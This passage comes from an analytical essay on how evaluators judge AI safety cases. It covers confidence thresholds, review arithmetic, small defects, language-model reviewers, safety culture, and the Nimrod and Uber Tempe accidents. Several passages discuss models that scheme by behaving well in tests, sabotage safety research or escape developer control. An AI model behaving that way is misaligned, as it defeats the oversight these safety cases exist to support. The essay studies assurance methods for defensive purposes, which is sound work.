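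The reply deals with the extreme counterexamples by relying on the evaluator to notice a bad claim before doing the arithmetic. Moderately doubtful claims are harder, because an evaluator might accept each one as true and still feel uneasy about the set. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that numbers help here by exposing claims that are true but less certain than the rest. That seems reasonable, but they support the method with worked examples, not the kind of trial that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

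### The case for qualitative judgement

Practitioners mostly don't use such calculations. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They also mentioned the extra work, the lack of guidance and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

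The interviewers recruited people through their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical. A preference for peer review also doesn't show that peer review catches more weak cases. Graydon and Holloway raised the same objection to the survey of experts who liked a quantitative technique.

Bloomfield and Rushby's stronger point is that a calculation may do more harm than an equally unreliable written judgement, because it looks precise. They cite the Challenger space shuttle, where engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

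Describing confidence in words can also mislead people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to a major strategic failure. If one committee member takes "high confidence" to mean 80% and another takes it to mean 99.9%, they may both approve a system despite having very different levels of confidence in it.

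*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a new way to calculate confidence by carrying belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, and illustrates it with a simple example. The demonstration is useful, but Graydon and Holloway found this kind of support insufficient ten years earlier.

Numbers seem safest for finding problems in a case. An evaluator can reject a case because one required claim falls short of the threshold, without trusting an elaborate formula. Accepting a case because a formula gives 99.9% confidence requires much more trust in the formula and its inputs. When the result depends on a guess, the evaluator should try other guesses and report whether the verdict changes.

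### How many accepted cases are weak

A threshold helps only if reviewers can tell when a case fails to meet it. In a simple model of imperfect review, developers submit 1,000 cases, 30% of which are weak, and reviewers accept 40% of the weak cases and 90% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, because nobody has good figures for AI safety cases.

The reviewers accept 120 of the 300 weak cases and 630 of the 700 sound ones, so 120 of the 750 accepted cases are weak. The review reduces the share of weak cases from 30% of those submitted to 16% of those accepted.

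Now suppose developers may resubmit a rejected case twice, and they change only the wording. If the reviews are independent, a weak case is rejected all three times with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. So about 78% of weak cases eventually pass, along with nearly all the sound ones.

| | Weak cases | Sound cases | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Accepted after one review | 120 | 630 | 16% |
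| Accepted after up to three reviews | 235 | 699 | 25% |

With unlimited attempts, every case would eventually pass and the share would return to 30%. The review would delay weak cases without keeping any out.

These results assume, among other things, that every developer keeps resubmitting and that nobody repairs a rejected case first. In practice, some developers would give up. If developers properly repaired half of the rejected weak cases before each resubmission, only about 17% of accepted cases would be weak, almost the same as after a single review. Resubmission is therefore harmless, or even useful, when developers fix what the reviewers found.

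The assumption that reviews are independent has a more surprising effect. Each independent review gives a weak case a new chance with people who don't know why it failed. If the second team reads the first team's findings and checks those faults first, an unchanged case should rarely pass. If the same team reviews the case again and repeats its first verdict, the share stays at 16%. Repeated reviews can also lead to more weak cases being accepted than the model predicts, if reviewers get tired of refusing or start to assume that a third version must be better.

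The share of accepted cases that are weak also depends on how many weak cases developers submit. If 60% of submitted cases were weak, the same single review would leave 40% of accepted cases weak. A regulator that sees a low rejection rate can't tell from that alone whether developers write good cases or its reviewers miss bad ones.

Most weak cases may concern safe systems, so the share of weak cases isn't the share of unsafe systems. If one in 50 accepted weak cases concerns an unsafe system, and no sound case does, then about 0.3% of accepted systems are unsafe after a single review and 0.5% after repeated reviews, both above the 0.1% limit. With a single review and no resubmission, reviewers could get just below the limit by passing 10% of weak cases instead of 40%.

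### When no case can meet the threshold

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies could meet a strict threshold if AI systems that outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrive within a few years. A safety case for such systems might have to address existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

This is difficult partly because a company would have to protect its model's weights from theft by the most capable governments, and doing so might take more than a few years or severely slow its work. The company would also have to rule out scheming, even though a scheming model would have a reason to behave well in tests.

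Suppose the company must keep the total risk below 0.25%, and unusually favourable evidence has brought the chance that its model is scheming down to 3%. If the company has to assume that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe, it needs further evidence that is about 12 times as likely to appear if the model is not scheming as if it is. The company might instead try to show that its controls would contain a scheming model. But it would have to build and test those controls in a hurry, and the risk of stolen weights would still count towards the same 0.25%.

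Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety research. The company would then have to show that those systems had not sabotaged the work, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

The next step in the argument is that a company unable to make such a case probably wouldn't stop. It might be able to wait a few weeks, but if the missing research took years, competitors would overtake it. On this view, a relatively careful company might even be right to continue, because it could use its own models to reduce the risk from less careful rivals.

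The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. The first half depends on uncertain estimates of how likely scheming is and how fast AI will develop, but the evidence from current tests gives little reason to expect 99.75% confidence. The second half requires a company to judge that it is more careful than its rivals, and nearly every company has a motive to think so. The conclusion would also change if governments held all the major developers to the same threshold, since a company that stopped would no longer fall behind its rivals.

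If the threshold is a 0.1% risk and the evaluator cannot get the risk estimate below 3%, the safety case has failed. The evaluator should say so and name the evidence that would change the verdict. Relaxing the threshold afterwards because nobody can meet it would base the verdict on convenience rather than safety.

The evaluator can also look for a decision with lower stakes. The developer might let a few people use the model under close supervision, keep the weights in one secure place, or remove the tools that make the worst outcomes possible. Each restriction makes a mistake less harmful or easier to reverse, so a case that is too weak for a public release might be strong enough for a limited trial. This works only if the restrictions hold, and the developer has to support that claim too. For a model that might escape its developer's control, even a trial inside the company could be too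 dangerous.

Sometimes a company or government will want to go ahead anyway, perhaps because it believes a rival's system would be worse. That decision might be defensible, but it needs its own evidence, including evidence about the rival. The evaluator should record it as a decision to accept a risk, with the estimated size of the risk and the name of the person who accepted it, and should not mark the safety case as passed.

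## How small defects affect the verdict

A long safety case usually contains many errors, most of them irrelevant to the decision. To reach a verdict, an evaluator has to decide which findings matter.

A defect is small if, after it is corrected, the safety case still supports its top claim with the confidence the decision requires. Correcting a defect means replacing the error with the truth, without adding new evidence to make up for any lost support.

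An evaluator who compares safety cases by counting errors may prefer the weaker one. One safety case for the chatbot might have 25 clerical errors, such as misspelt names and broken cross-references, but its key claims are sound, and an editor could fix every error without changing the argument. Another might be well written and have only one error, a statement that the testers switched off the safety filters when the filters were in fact on. Once someone corrects that statement, the filters might explain why the model failed its tests, so the case no longer shows that the model lacks the capability.

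Small defects can add up to a large one. Suppose the decision needs 99% confidence, the evaluator has 99.9%, and each of ten corrections would lower that by half a percentage point. Any one correction would leave confidence above 99%, but all ten would reduce it to 94.9%. The evaluator should therefore check whether the top claim would still hold with all the corrections made.

Often nobody knows whether a defect is small until somebody has traced its cause. Suppose the chatbot's developer claims that fewer than 1 in 500 conversations produce a dangerous answer. The text reports 3,000 test conversations with no dangerous answers, but a table gives the number as 300. If the table has a misprint, the 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000 and the tests support the claim. If the developer ran only 300 conversations, the bound is 1 in 100 and they don't. Evaluators can find out which number is right only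 by checking the test log.

A dangerous defect can also involve very few words. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) edited descriptions of published machine learning experiments to introduce a serious flaw into each method. The descriptions had a median length of about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

### Small defects that lead to large ones

In a set of hypotheses about automating safety cases, Bloomfield remarks that editorial issues can lead to "Eureka moments". He gives no example, but one might be an evaluator asking why the chatbot case refers to "novices" in one section and "users" in another, expecting the developer to pick one word. The developer might then realise that it tested only novices, although its top claim covers all users.

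Bloomfield also tried using Gemini to translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form and back into English. The final version matched the original in 101 cases and kept the meaning with minor differences in 148. In the other 36, about 13%, the meaning changed or part of it disappeared. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". Some problems arose because the logical form was too simple for complicated claims. But some of the original claims lacked a verb, and Bloomfield suggests that hard-to-translate claims may need attention. Failed translations could give an evaluator an easy way to find claims to reread.

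Following up small defects therefore has some value, even when each one looks trivial. We don't know how much, because people remember the misprints that exposed a serious fault more readily than the many that didn't.

### What small defects suggest about the rest

Suppose an evaluator picks 20 test records at random and finds errors in three. The best estimate is that 15% of the records are faulty, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the safety case relies on 400 records, between about 13 and 150 could be faulty. Even a sample of 20 with no errors would be compatible with a fault rate of up to about 14%.

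This calculation requires a random sample. Nuclear inspectors sample the most important and uncertain parts of a case, so they can't apply the fault rate they find there to the whole document.

The fault rate in a sample of records is also only indirect evidence about whether a key claim is false. The same organisation produced both, so a high fault rate suggests carelessness that may also have affected the claim. Suppose that 20% of developers are careless, and that a sample as bad as this one turns up in 60% of their cases but in only 5% of careful developers' cases. After seeing the sample, the evaluator should be 75% sure that this developer is careless. If a particular key claim is false in 20% of careless developers' cases and 5% of careful ones', the chance that it is false in this case has risen from 8% to about 16%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few faulty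 records could double an evaluator's doubt about a claim and still leave it likely to be true.

A small defect is stronger evidence against a key claim when both come from the same work. A technical writer's spelling mistake is weak evidence about the laboratory's work. A test log that names the wrong version of the model is more worrying, because the developer may have tested a different model from the one it plans to release. Correct spelling has become less reassuring, since a developer can have a language model tidy the prose without anyone checking the tests.

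Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe a real example in which somebody found, after a company had issued a safety case, that one piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This minor fault cast doubt on every test that used the equipment, and those tests supported many different branches of the argument. They also imagine an extreme example in which one person approves ten verification reports between 16:50 and 17:00 on a Friday. Each approval looks fine by itself, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the times.

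### Estimating the defects nobody found

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If they also found half of all the defects, their 15 must be half of the total, so the total is 30. In general, the estimate is

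N = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two reviewers' counts and m is the number in common. Together the reviewers have seen 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 defects, which leaves about five unseen.

The method assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other defect to be found by the second. Reviewers who think alike violate this assumption because they notice and overlook the same things. Suppose a case has 50 defects, 25 that are easy to spot and 25 that neither reviewer knows to look for. If each reviewer independently finds 80% of the easy ones, they will typically find 20 each, with 16 in common. The formula then gives a total of 25. The reviewers have found 24 between them, so they would conclude that only one is left, when there are really 26.

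Reviewers with different specialities can produce the opposite error. If one checks the biology and finds 20 defects, and the other checks the statistics and finds 15, they might have only two in common, and the formula would give a total of 150.

Deciding which findings are the same can also change the result. Bloomfield applied this method to the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini proposed for a software project. A general one from ChatGPT was that an abstract model of the software might conceal real faults, and a more specific one from Gemini was that a particular model left out timing and hardware failures. Counting these as the same defeater gives a lower estimate than counting them separately. Bloomfield's slides list missing traceability links (the records that connect a requirement to the work that meets it) as common to ChatGPT and Gemini, and later as specific to ChatGPT.

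The estimate also counts all defects equally, although five unseen misprints matter much less than one unseen false premise. Bloomfield tried restricting the calculation to the 20 biggest defeaters, which he called the "fat fish", and got an equally speculative estimate of about 30. A real review may have only two or three serious findings, which is too few for the overlap to give a useful estimate. The method is better for showing that a review is incomplete than for showing that it is nearly finished.

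### When checking details reassures too much

Dealing with small defects leaves less time for the rest of the review. If a reviewer has 80 hours and spends 45 minutes recording, querying and rechecking each of 25 clerical errors, that work takes nearly 19 hours, almost a quarter of the time available.

Checking most of a case may also make the reviewer overconfident. A reviewer who has checked 95 of the 100 items may feel that the case is 95% verified, even though the five remaining items could include a key claim that those checks do nothing to support.

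Large documents encourage reviewers to focus on presentation. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of such material may settle for a superficial review of its presentation. Reviewers can comment on layout without understanding the system, and the resulting list of findings looks like progress.

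People who write safety cases can misplace their effort in the same way. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking) reports that British naval equipment with very little potential for harm often has a lengthy safety case, while accident investigations for complex systems find serious issues that the safety case overlooked. It attributes this partly to a standard list of 13 topics, which tempts writers to cover each one at about the same length, whether or not it is relevant. The evidence is professional experience rather than a count of cases, though the official inquiry into the RAF Nimrod accident also criticised obscure and overlong documents.

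Minor findings could weaken a verdict even when the evaluator has found the major one, possibly because of the "dilution effect" that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981. People who receive irrelevant details along with an informative fact tend to draw weaker conclusions from the fact than people who receive it alone. A committee that reads about one false premise among 25 remarks on formatting might therefore treat the premise less seriously than if it had read about the premise alone. Medical journals have also tested reviewers by planting errors in papers, and reviewers have often missed serious ones.

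Both kinds of experiment differ greatly from safety-case review. Participants in dilution experiments typically make quick predictions about strangers from short descriptions. Journal reviewers usually work alone, and they can't visit the laboratory or demand the original records. A safety-case evaluator may have colleagues, several weeks and the power to ask questions. These could improve the evaluator's judgment, although having a much longer document to read could make it worse.

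No published experiment seems to have planted faults in a safety case and counted how many its readers found. The Aspen project, described in *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation*, came closer than most by having developers, operators and users debate the cases for a software service throughout its life. Service failures still occurred. Without a similar project that had no such debates, nobody can tell whether they prevented other failures.

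### Language models as reviewers

Language models could help with small defects because they can read 500 pages without tiring, but they had mixed results in Bloomfield's 2025 trial. Gemini and ChatGPT listed many of the same main risks, such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements. Each also listed some that the other missed, including doubts about the logic of the safety case itself (Gemini) and false confidence in the tools (ChatGPT). Neither found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important.

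He warns that generating defeaters with a language model is "somewhat addictive" and can displace the user's own thinking. A long list can also obscure the key issues, and the fluent, persuasive wording of each item adds to that danger. An evaluator who asks for 40 doubts and answers 39 of them may still have missed the one that would overturn the case.

*Tampered ML* provides larger-scale evidence on whether models can recognise a serious flaw. Ebadian and colleagues built 1,858 pairs, each an original experiment proposal and a tampered version of it, and asked models which was methodologically sounder. They showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored about 43%, largely because its answer often changed when the order did.

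The models often identified the flaw but misjudged its importance. Sometimes they rated the tampered version higher because it was more specific or closer to standard practice. In one example, a model identified an information leak in a proposal but rated the proposal higher because it disclosed the leak. A human evaluator could make the same mistake when a developer admits a limitation. Admitting it is good practice, but the limitation still counts against the claim.

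A real evaluator can't compare a safety case with an untampered copy. When the models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion, since human validation suggested that about 86% of the planted flaws were clear and consequential. Ebadian and colleagues also left out pairs that several models found easy, which lowers the scores. But a real proposal may have several interacting flaws, and the researchers expect models to be less reliable in such cases. The proposals were short descriptions of machine learning experiments, so the scores don't measure how often models would detect flaws in safety cases.

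Yu and colleagues tested models on real assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 produced 960 reviews of four cases, including ones for an infusion pump and a self-driving car component. The models rated each case on a five-point scale for four qualities, such as how easy the argument was to follow. Their average ratings were similar, but they agreed poorly on individual cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, nine of the twelve results were below zero and the highest was 0.15.

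The infusion pump case contained both kinds of defect. Two of its goals had the same label, which is a clerical error. One of those goals stated that the pump's designers had dealt with the danger of an overdose, but the case offered no argument or evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the missing support and suggested what evidence to add. Yet the models sometimes failed to list all the duplicate labels even when told to, although a short script could find every one. They also referred to parts of a case that didn't exist. The researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't measure how many the models missed. Instead, they measured how useful the reviews seemed to an expert.

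*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 earlier works for NASA, eight of which studied whether their method worked. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had already found in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples were published before the models' training data was collected, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. They conclude that no study up to May 2025 had demonstrated that the tools work for this purpose. Supervising a language model also differs from reviewing a case, and nobody had measured how well people supervise one. They suggest comparing the models with the cheaper alternative of giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

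Human experts don't provide a very firm standard for judging the models' output. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' scores for model-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the collider's protection system. The experts scored what each defeater said was wrong, where the problem lay and why it mattered. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. They gave the same score to 42 out of 75 cruise control defeaters on why the problem mattered, about as many as chance would produce.

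That result looks worse than it is, because both experts gave most of the defeaters the top score, which left little room for agreement beyond chance. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software that predicted the ratings fairly well, but the ratings measured whether a defeater was specific and reasonable. A specific, reasonable doubt about a minor component would score highly, so an evaluator can't use the software to identify which doubts would overturn the top claim.

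### Ranking findings by their effect

An evaluator can do that ranking by asking what the worst plausible explanation of each finding is and whether the top claim would still hold if that explanation were true. For the chatbot, the list might begin like this.

| Finding | Worst plausible explanation | Effect on the top claim | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's name is misspelt | A typing error | None | Correct it |
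| The text gives 3,000 conversations and the table gives 300 | The developer ran only 300 | The tests no longer support it | Check the log before deciding |
| A test log names an earlier model | The results belong to a different model | The tests no longer support it | Check which model the developer tested |
| The case says the filters were off, but they were on | Already confirmed | The tests no longer support it | Refuse, and ask for new tests |

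Ranking findings by their worst explanation keeps potentially serious ones near the top until someone has traced them. But an imaginative evaluator can connect almost any misprint to a disaster, so the explanation has to be plausible, and colleagues may disagree about whether it is.

Reviews don't always rank their findings. The summary of *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists nine gaps, including both failure to follow the rules of the notation and weak evidence for key premises. Someone who reads only the summary could think these two equally important, though the difference is clearer in the review's counter-cases.

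There is a little evidence that ranking concerns by severity helps. In tests on 896 of the harder pairs in *Tampered ML*, two models did better when they received separate reviews of both designs with the concerns grouped by severity. They also did better when told that one design had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Similarly, in experiments on software inspection, human reviewers who each looked for particular kinds of fault found more than those with a general checklist, who did no better than reviewers with no method. But a reviewer assigned one type of flaw may ignore the others, so somebody has to make sure the assignments cover everything important.

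### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis quantifies the ranking. The evaluator changes their confidence in one part of the case and calculates how much their confidence in the top claim changes.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that has two independent pieces of evidence. A formal proof would fully establish that the algorithm is correct, but nobody has reviewed it yet, so confidence in the proof is only 50%. The engineers are 90% confident in their test results, but give those results only 17% weight as support for the claim. If there is no other evidence, confidence in the claim is

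1 − (1 − 0.50 × 1.00) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.17), or about 58%.

If an expert review raises confidence in the proof to 90%, the figure rises to about 92%. Perfecting the test records would add less than one percentage point. A reviewer with a spare day should therefore spend it on the proof, even if the test records contain more errors.

The usual diagram of a safety case doesn't show when separate branches rely on the same person or piece of equipment. Hobbs and colleagues added this information to an example train control safety case with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. Their program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved less than three hours after receiving it. She had approved almost all of the verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

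The flag is only a reason to ask questions. Three hours allows about six minutes a page, which might be enough for an expert. The program was based on the assumption that a proper review would take longer. If Green did the work well, nothing needs to change. Otherwise, the company can have someone else check the reports before it issues the case.

The 67.68% figure depends on estimated confidence levels, so it isn't precise to two decimal places. Hobbs and colleagues treat those levels as starting points and compare ratios, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adding names, dates and equipment by hand was tedious, although a company could take much of this information from its existing records. The researchers admit that the list of possible shared influences is endless. A sensitivity analysis covers only what is in the case, so it can't reveal that the developer forgot a whole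 type of misuse.

### Key claims first, and two lists of findings

Evaluators can avoid much of the distraction by judging the key claims before they correct anything else. If the chatbot's filters were on during the tests, the evaluator can reject the case on the first day without correcting the 25 misprints. Barrett's team recommends that evaluators ask the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest, and ideally form their own view before reading the answer.

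An evaluator who starts with the key claims may miss some of the lucky discoveries that come from following up small oddities, and developers may learn that nobody reads the rest of the case. Sampling a few passages from less important sections after the main judgement would reduce both risks. The evaluator also has to identify the key claims correctly, which is difficult when the developer has left one unstated.

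The decision letter should list corrections separately from grounds for refusal. If all 26 findings were in one list, the chatbot's developer could fix the 25 misprints, resubmit the case and truthfully report that it had dealt with 96% of the evaluator's concerns. Separate lists would make it clear that the developer had not addressed the only ground for refusal.

Listing corrections separately from grounds for refusal makes the corrections easier to ignore, and gives the developer a reason to argue that a serious finding is only a correction. The evaluator should also look for patterns among the corrections. If several misprints come from the same failure to control test records, that failure may be a ground for refusal, even though each misprint remains a correction.

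## Safety culture and the acceptance of weak cases

An evaluator can only rank doubts that somebody has raised. Safety culture, an organisation's shared habits around raising, recording and acting on doubts about safety, largely determines whether a developer's staff raise theirs.

Written procedures don't reveal those habits. The chatbot's developer may have a rule that any engineer can halt a release. Suppose an engineer does so two days before a launch. If her colleagues thank her and look into the problem, other people will use the rule too. If her manager asks why she didn't raise it earlier, the next engineer will probably keep quiet, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

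Good intentions don't guarantee a good safety culture either. After the RAF lost the Nimrod aircraft XV230 in 2006, a coroner accused the Ministry of Defence of a "cavalier approach to safety". Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), thought this unjustified. His executive summary attributes the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

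In a later speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave borrows a description of safety culture from the psychologist James Reason. In Reason's description, people report errors and near misses, and the organisation treats them fairly when they do. The organisation also learns from these reports and adapts to new circumstances without losing its focus on safety. Haddon-Cave adds a habit of questioning, in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?" An organisation can have some of these habits and lack others. For example, its staff might report every fault to a database, but the organisation might learn nothing because nobody reads it.

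### From unspoken doubts to strong-looking cases

Culture matters to an evaluator because of an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

- (a) A safety case records only the doubts that its authors were willing to raise.
- (b) Evaluators see mostly what the case records.
- (c) A poor culture therefore produces cases that look stronger than they are.

Premise (a) is too strong. Authors also leave out doubts that never occurred to them, and a test log can reveal a problem that nobody meant to raise. The argument needs only the weaker premise that people in the organisation sometimes have serious doubts that never reach the case. Accident investigations support this. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, people had detected unsafe conditions before the loss in a surprisingly large number of accidents. But investigators search harder for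 ignored warnings after an accident than anyone does when nothing has gone wrong, so this evidence can't show how often staff keep quiet.

The less access an evaluator has, the truer premise (b) is. A nuclear inspector can check a claim about a pump against the test records and then inspect the pump itself. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case had only public documents, so premise (b) was almost entirely true for them.

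Two identical safety cases can deserve different amounts of trust if they come from companies with different safety cultures. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 20% of chatbots have a certain serious flaw and that the developer's staff notice it 80% of the time. In a company with a good culture, a flaw that the staff notice gets into the safety case 90% of the time. In a company with a poor culture, it gets in 25% of the time. When an evaluator reads a case that doesn't mention the flaw, the chance that the chatbot has it falls from 20% to about 7% for the first company, but only to about 17% for the second.

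An evaluator who ignores safety culture may prefer the wrong company. A guarded developer that lists four doubts and answers them all may look safer than a frank one that lists ten and leaves two open.

The conclusion doesn't hold for every case, because a poor culture also leaves faults that an attentive reader can find, such as the mistakes people make when they rush a safety case. Whether such a case passes depends on its readers, and the readers of the Nimrod's safety case were very inattentive.

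### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230 was on a routine reconnaissance mission over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and the other of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute. The crew carried out their emergency drills, sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier crew saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

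Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, and that a duct carrying very hot air had ignited it. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. The fire started in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a similar duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

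By then the aircraft's safety case was complete or nearly complete. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of the open hazards, the reports only vaguely recommended further work. BAE Systems had not properly assessed hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, and had left it both "Open" and "Unclassified".

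At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. The ministry's project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, also signed off without reading the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable".

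In another speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

### Why everyone signed

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it came from before the aircraft and its use had changed. BAE Systems' predecessor had added parts that brought fuel and heat closer together, the fleet was ageing, and by the late 1990s the RAF was flying it much more intensively.

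The assumption also made the safety case seem like a formality. When people think they already know whether the system is safe, reading the document carefully seems like a waste of time.

Meanwhile the ministry was reorganising and cutting costs. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The ministry's logistics organisation, which supported the aircraft, was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people once had to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Haddon-Cave found a culture that rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions, and so many safety committees that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

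The story fits premise (a) less well than one might expect. The doubt about the fatal hazard was in the paperwork, marked as unresolved. The failures came later, when BAE Systems concealed how much work it had left undone and the readers didn't check. Any evaluator who had gone through the hazard list and asked about the open entries would have found H73.

Culture was only part of the explanation. Haddon-Cave criticised several managers personally, and deliberate concealment is a different fault from a shared habit of not asking questions. His claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident was made with hindsight, but it is stronger than most such claims. The existing safety case had already identified the hazard, and dealing with the hot duct would have helped however the fuel escaped.

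### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind their writers to manage risk and not assume safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with the most effort spent on the worst hazards. The armed forces and their regulator, rather than contractors, would write them, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. According to a statement he made in December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

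Writing the safety case in-house brings in people who know the aircraft, but it does not by itself remove the assumption that the aircraft is safe. The ministry's own team and its contractors both made that assumption, and a crew that has landed safely a thousand times might hold it even more firmly. Haddon-Cave therefore proposed pairing in-house authorship with independent regulation and auditing.

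### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. Unlike the Nimrod, whose long record misled people, the car's automated driving system had very little record. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

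In its 2019 report, the board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively, and had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no separate manager for operational safety. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

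Uber suspended its tests on public roads and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car. It began monitoring operators in real time and stopped disabling the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. It also started building a safety management system, a formal way of finding and controlling risks, and later published a framework for a safety case.

A safety case might have helped before the crash, because it would have needed to include a claim that the operator would notice a hazard and react in time. Somebody could then have asked what would happen if the operator got bored. In a company where nobody asked, the safety case might have included the claim without evidence.

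The Uber crash is good evidence that a poor safety culture can weaken a system's safeguards, but it reveals little about how weak cases get accepted, because Uber had no formal safety plan for an evaluator to accept or reject. We also can't tell which of Uber's changes worked, because it made them together and sold its self-driving unit about two years after it resumed testing.

### Whether safety cases invite bias

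Some critics think that safety cases worsen confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook or explain away the rest.

An honest author can easily bias a safety case by checking only the results that threaten its claim. Suppose a chatbot attempts 200 laboratory planning tasks and completes 12. Surprised, the author examines the 12 successes and finds that eight of the answers had leaked into the training data. Excluding those eight tasks is legitimate and leaves four successes in 192, or 2%. But nobody examined the 188 failures, ten of which happened because a software tool was broken. With a working tool, the chatbot would have completed those ten tasks too, so the proper figure is 14 in 192, or 7%.

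Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), where she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her objections: people writing a safety case presume that the system is safe and then collect evidence for it, often after the system is finished, when a bad finding would be expensive and the case can no longer influence the design. At worst, they write the case only because somebody requires one. Leveson recommends that the analysis look for ways the system could be unsafe.

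An analyst with those instructions would have been pleased by the chatbot's 12 successes and looked for more among the failures. The analyst could make the opposite mistake by keeping the eight leaked answers and adding the ten from the broken tool, which gives 22 in 200, or 11%. Overestimating a dangerous capability usually does less harm than underestimating it, but somebody has to check both the successes and the failures to get an accurate figure.

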